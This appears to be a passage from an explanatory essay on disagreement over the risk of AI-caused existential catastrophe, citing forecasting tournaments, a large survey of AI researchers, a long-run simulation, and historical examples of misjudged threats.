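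In a 2024 follow-up on artificial intelligence, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks discussing their differences. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their median estimates for very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so a good deal of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive.

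Larger surveys find a similar spread. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, but more than a third gave 10% or higher.

Most of these people think humanity will probably survive the century. A person who thinks the odds are long disagrees with both the sceptics and most of those who are worried. That person could still be right, since experts can share blind spots, but the disagreement is a good reason to be less confident in a pessimistic estimate.

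Computer models don't settle the disagreement, because people have to choose the numbers that go into them. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Civilisation was active for about 38% of the time in the worst future and never collapsed in the best. Two futures couldn't collapse because the researchers had set both the risk of disaster and the rate of resource depletion to zero. The simulation can help show which assumptions matter most, such as how quickly a society uses up its resources, but it can't show which future is likely.

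People have both overestimated and underestimated past threats. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers adopted more productive kinds of wheat and rice. But in 1942, most residents of the Warsaw ghetto didn't believe that the Germans would murder them all.

Checking who has been right recently doesn't help much either. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare some of the tournament's short-term predictions with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and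 people who expected extinction did no better or worse than people who didn't.
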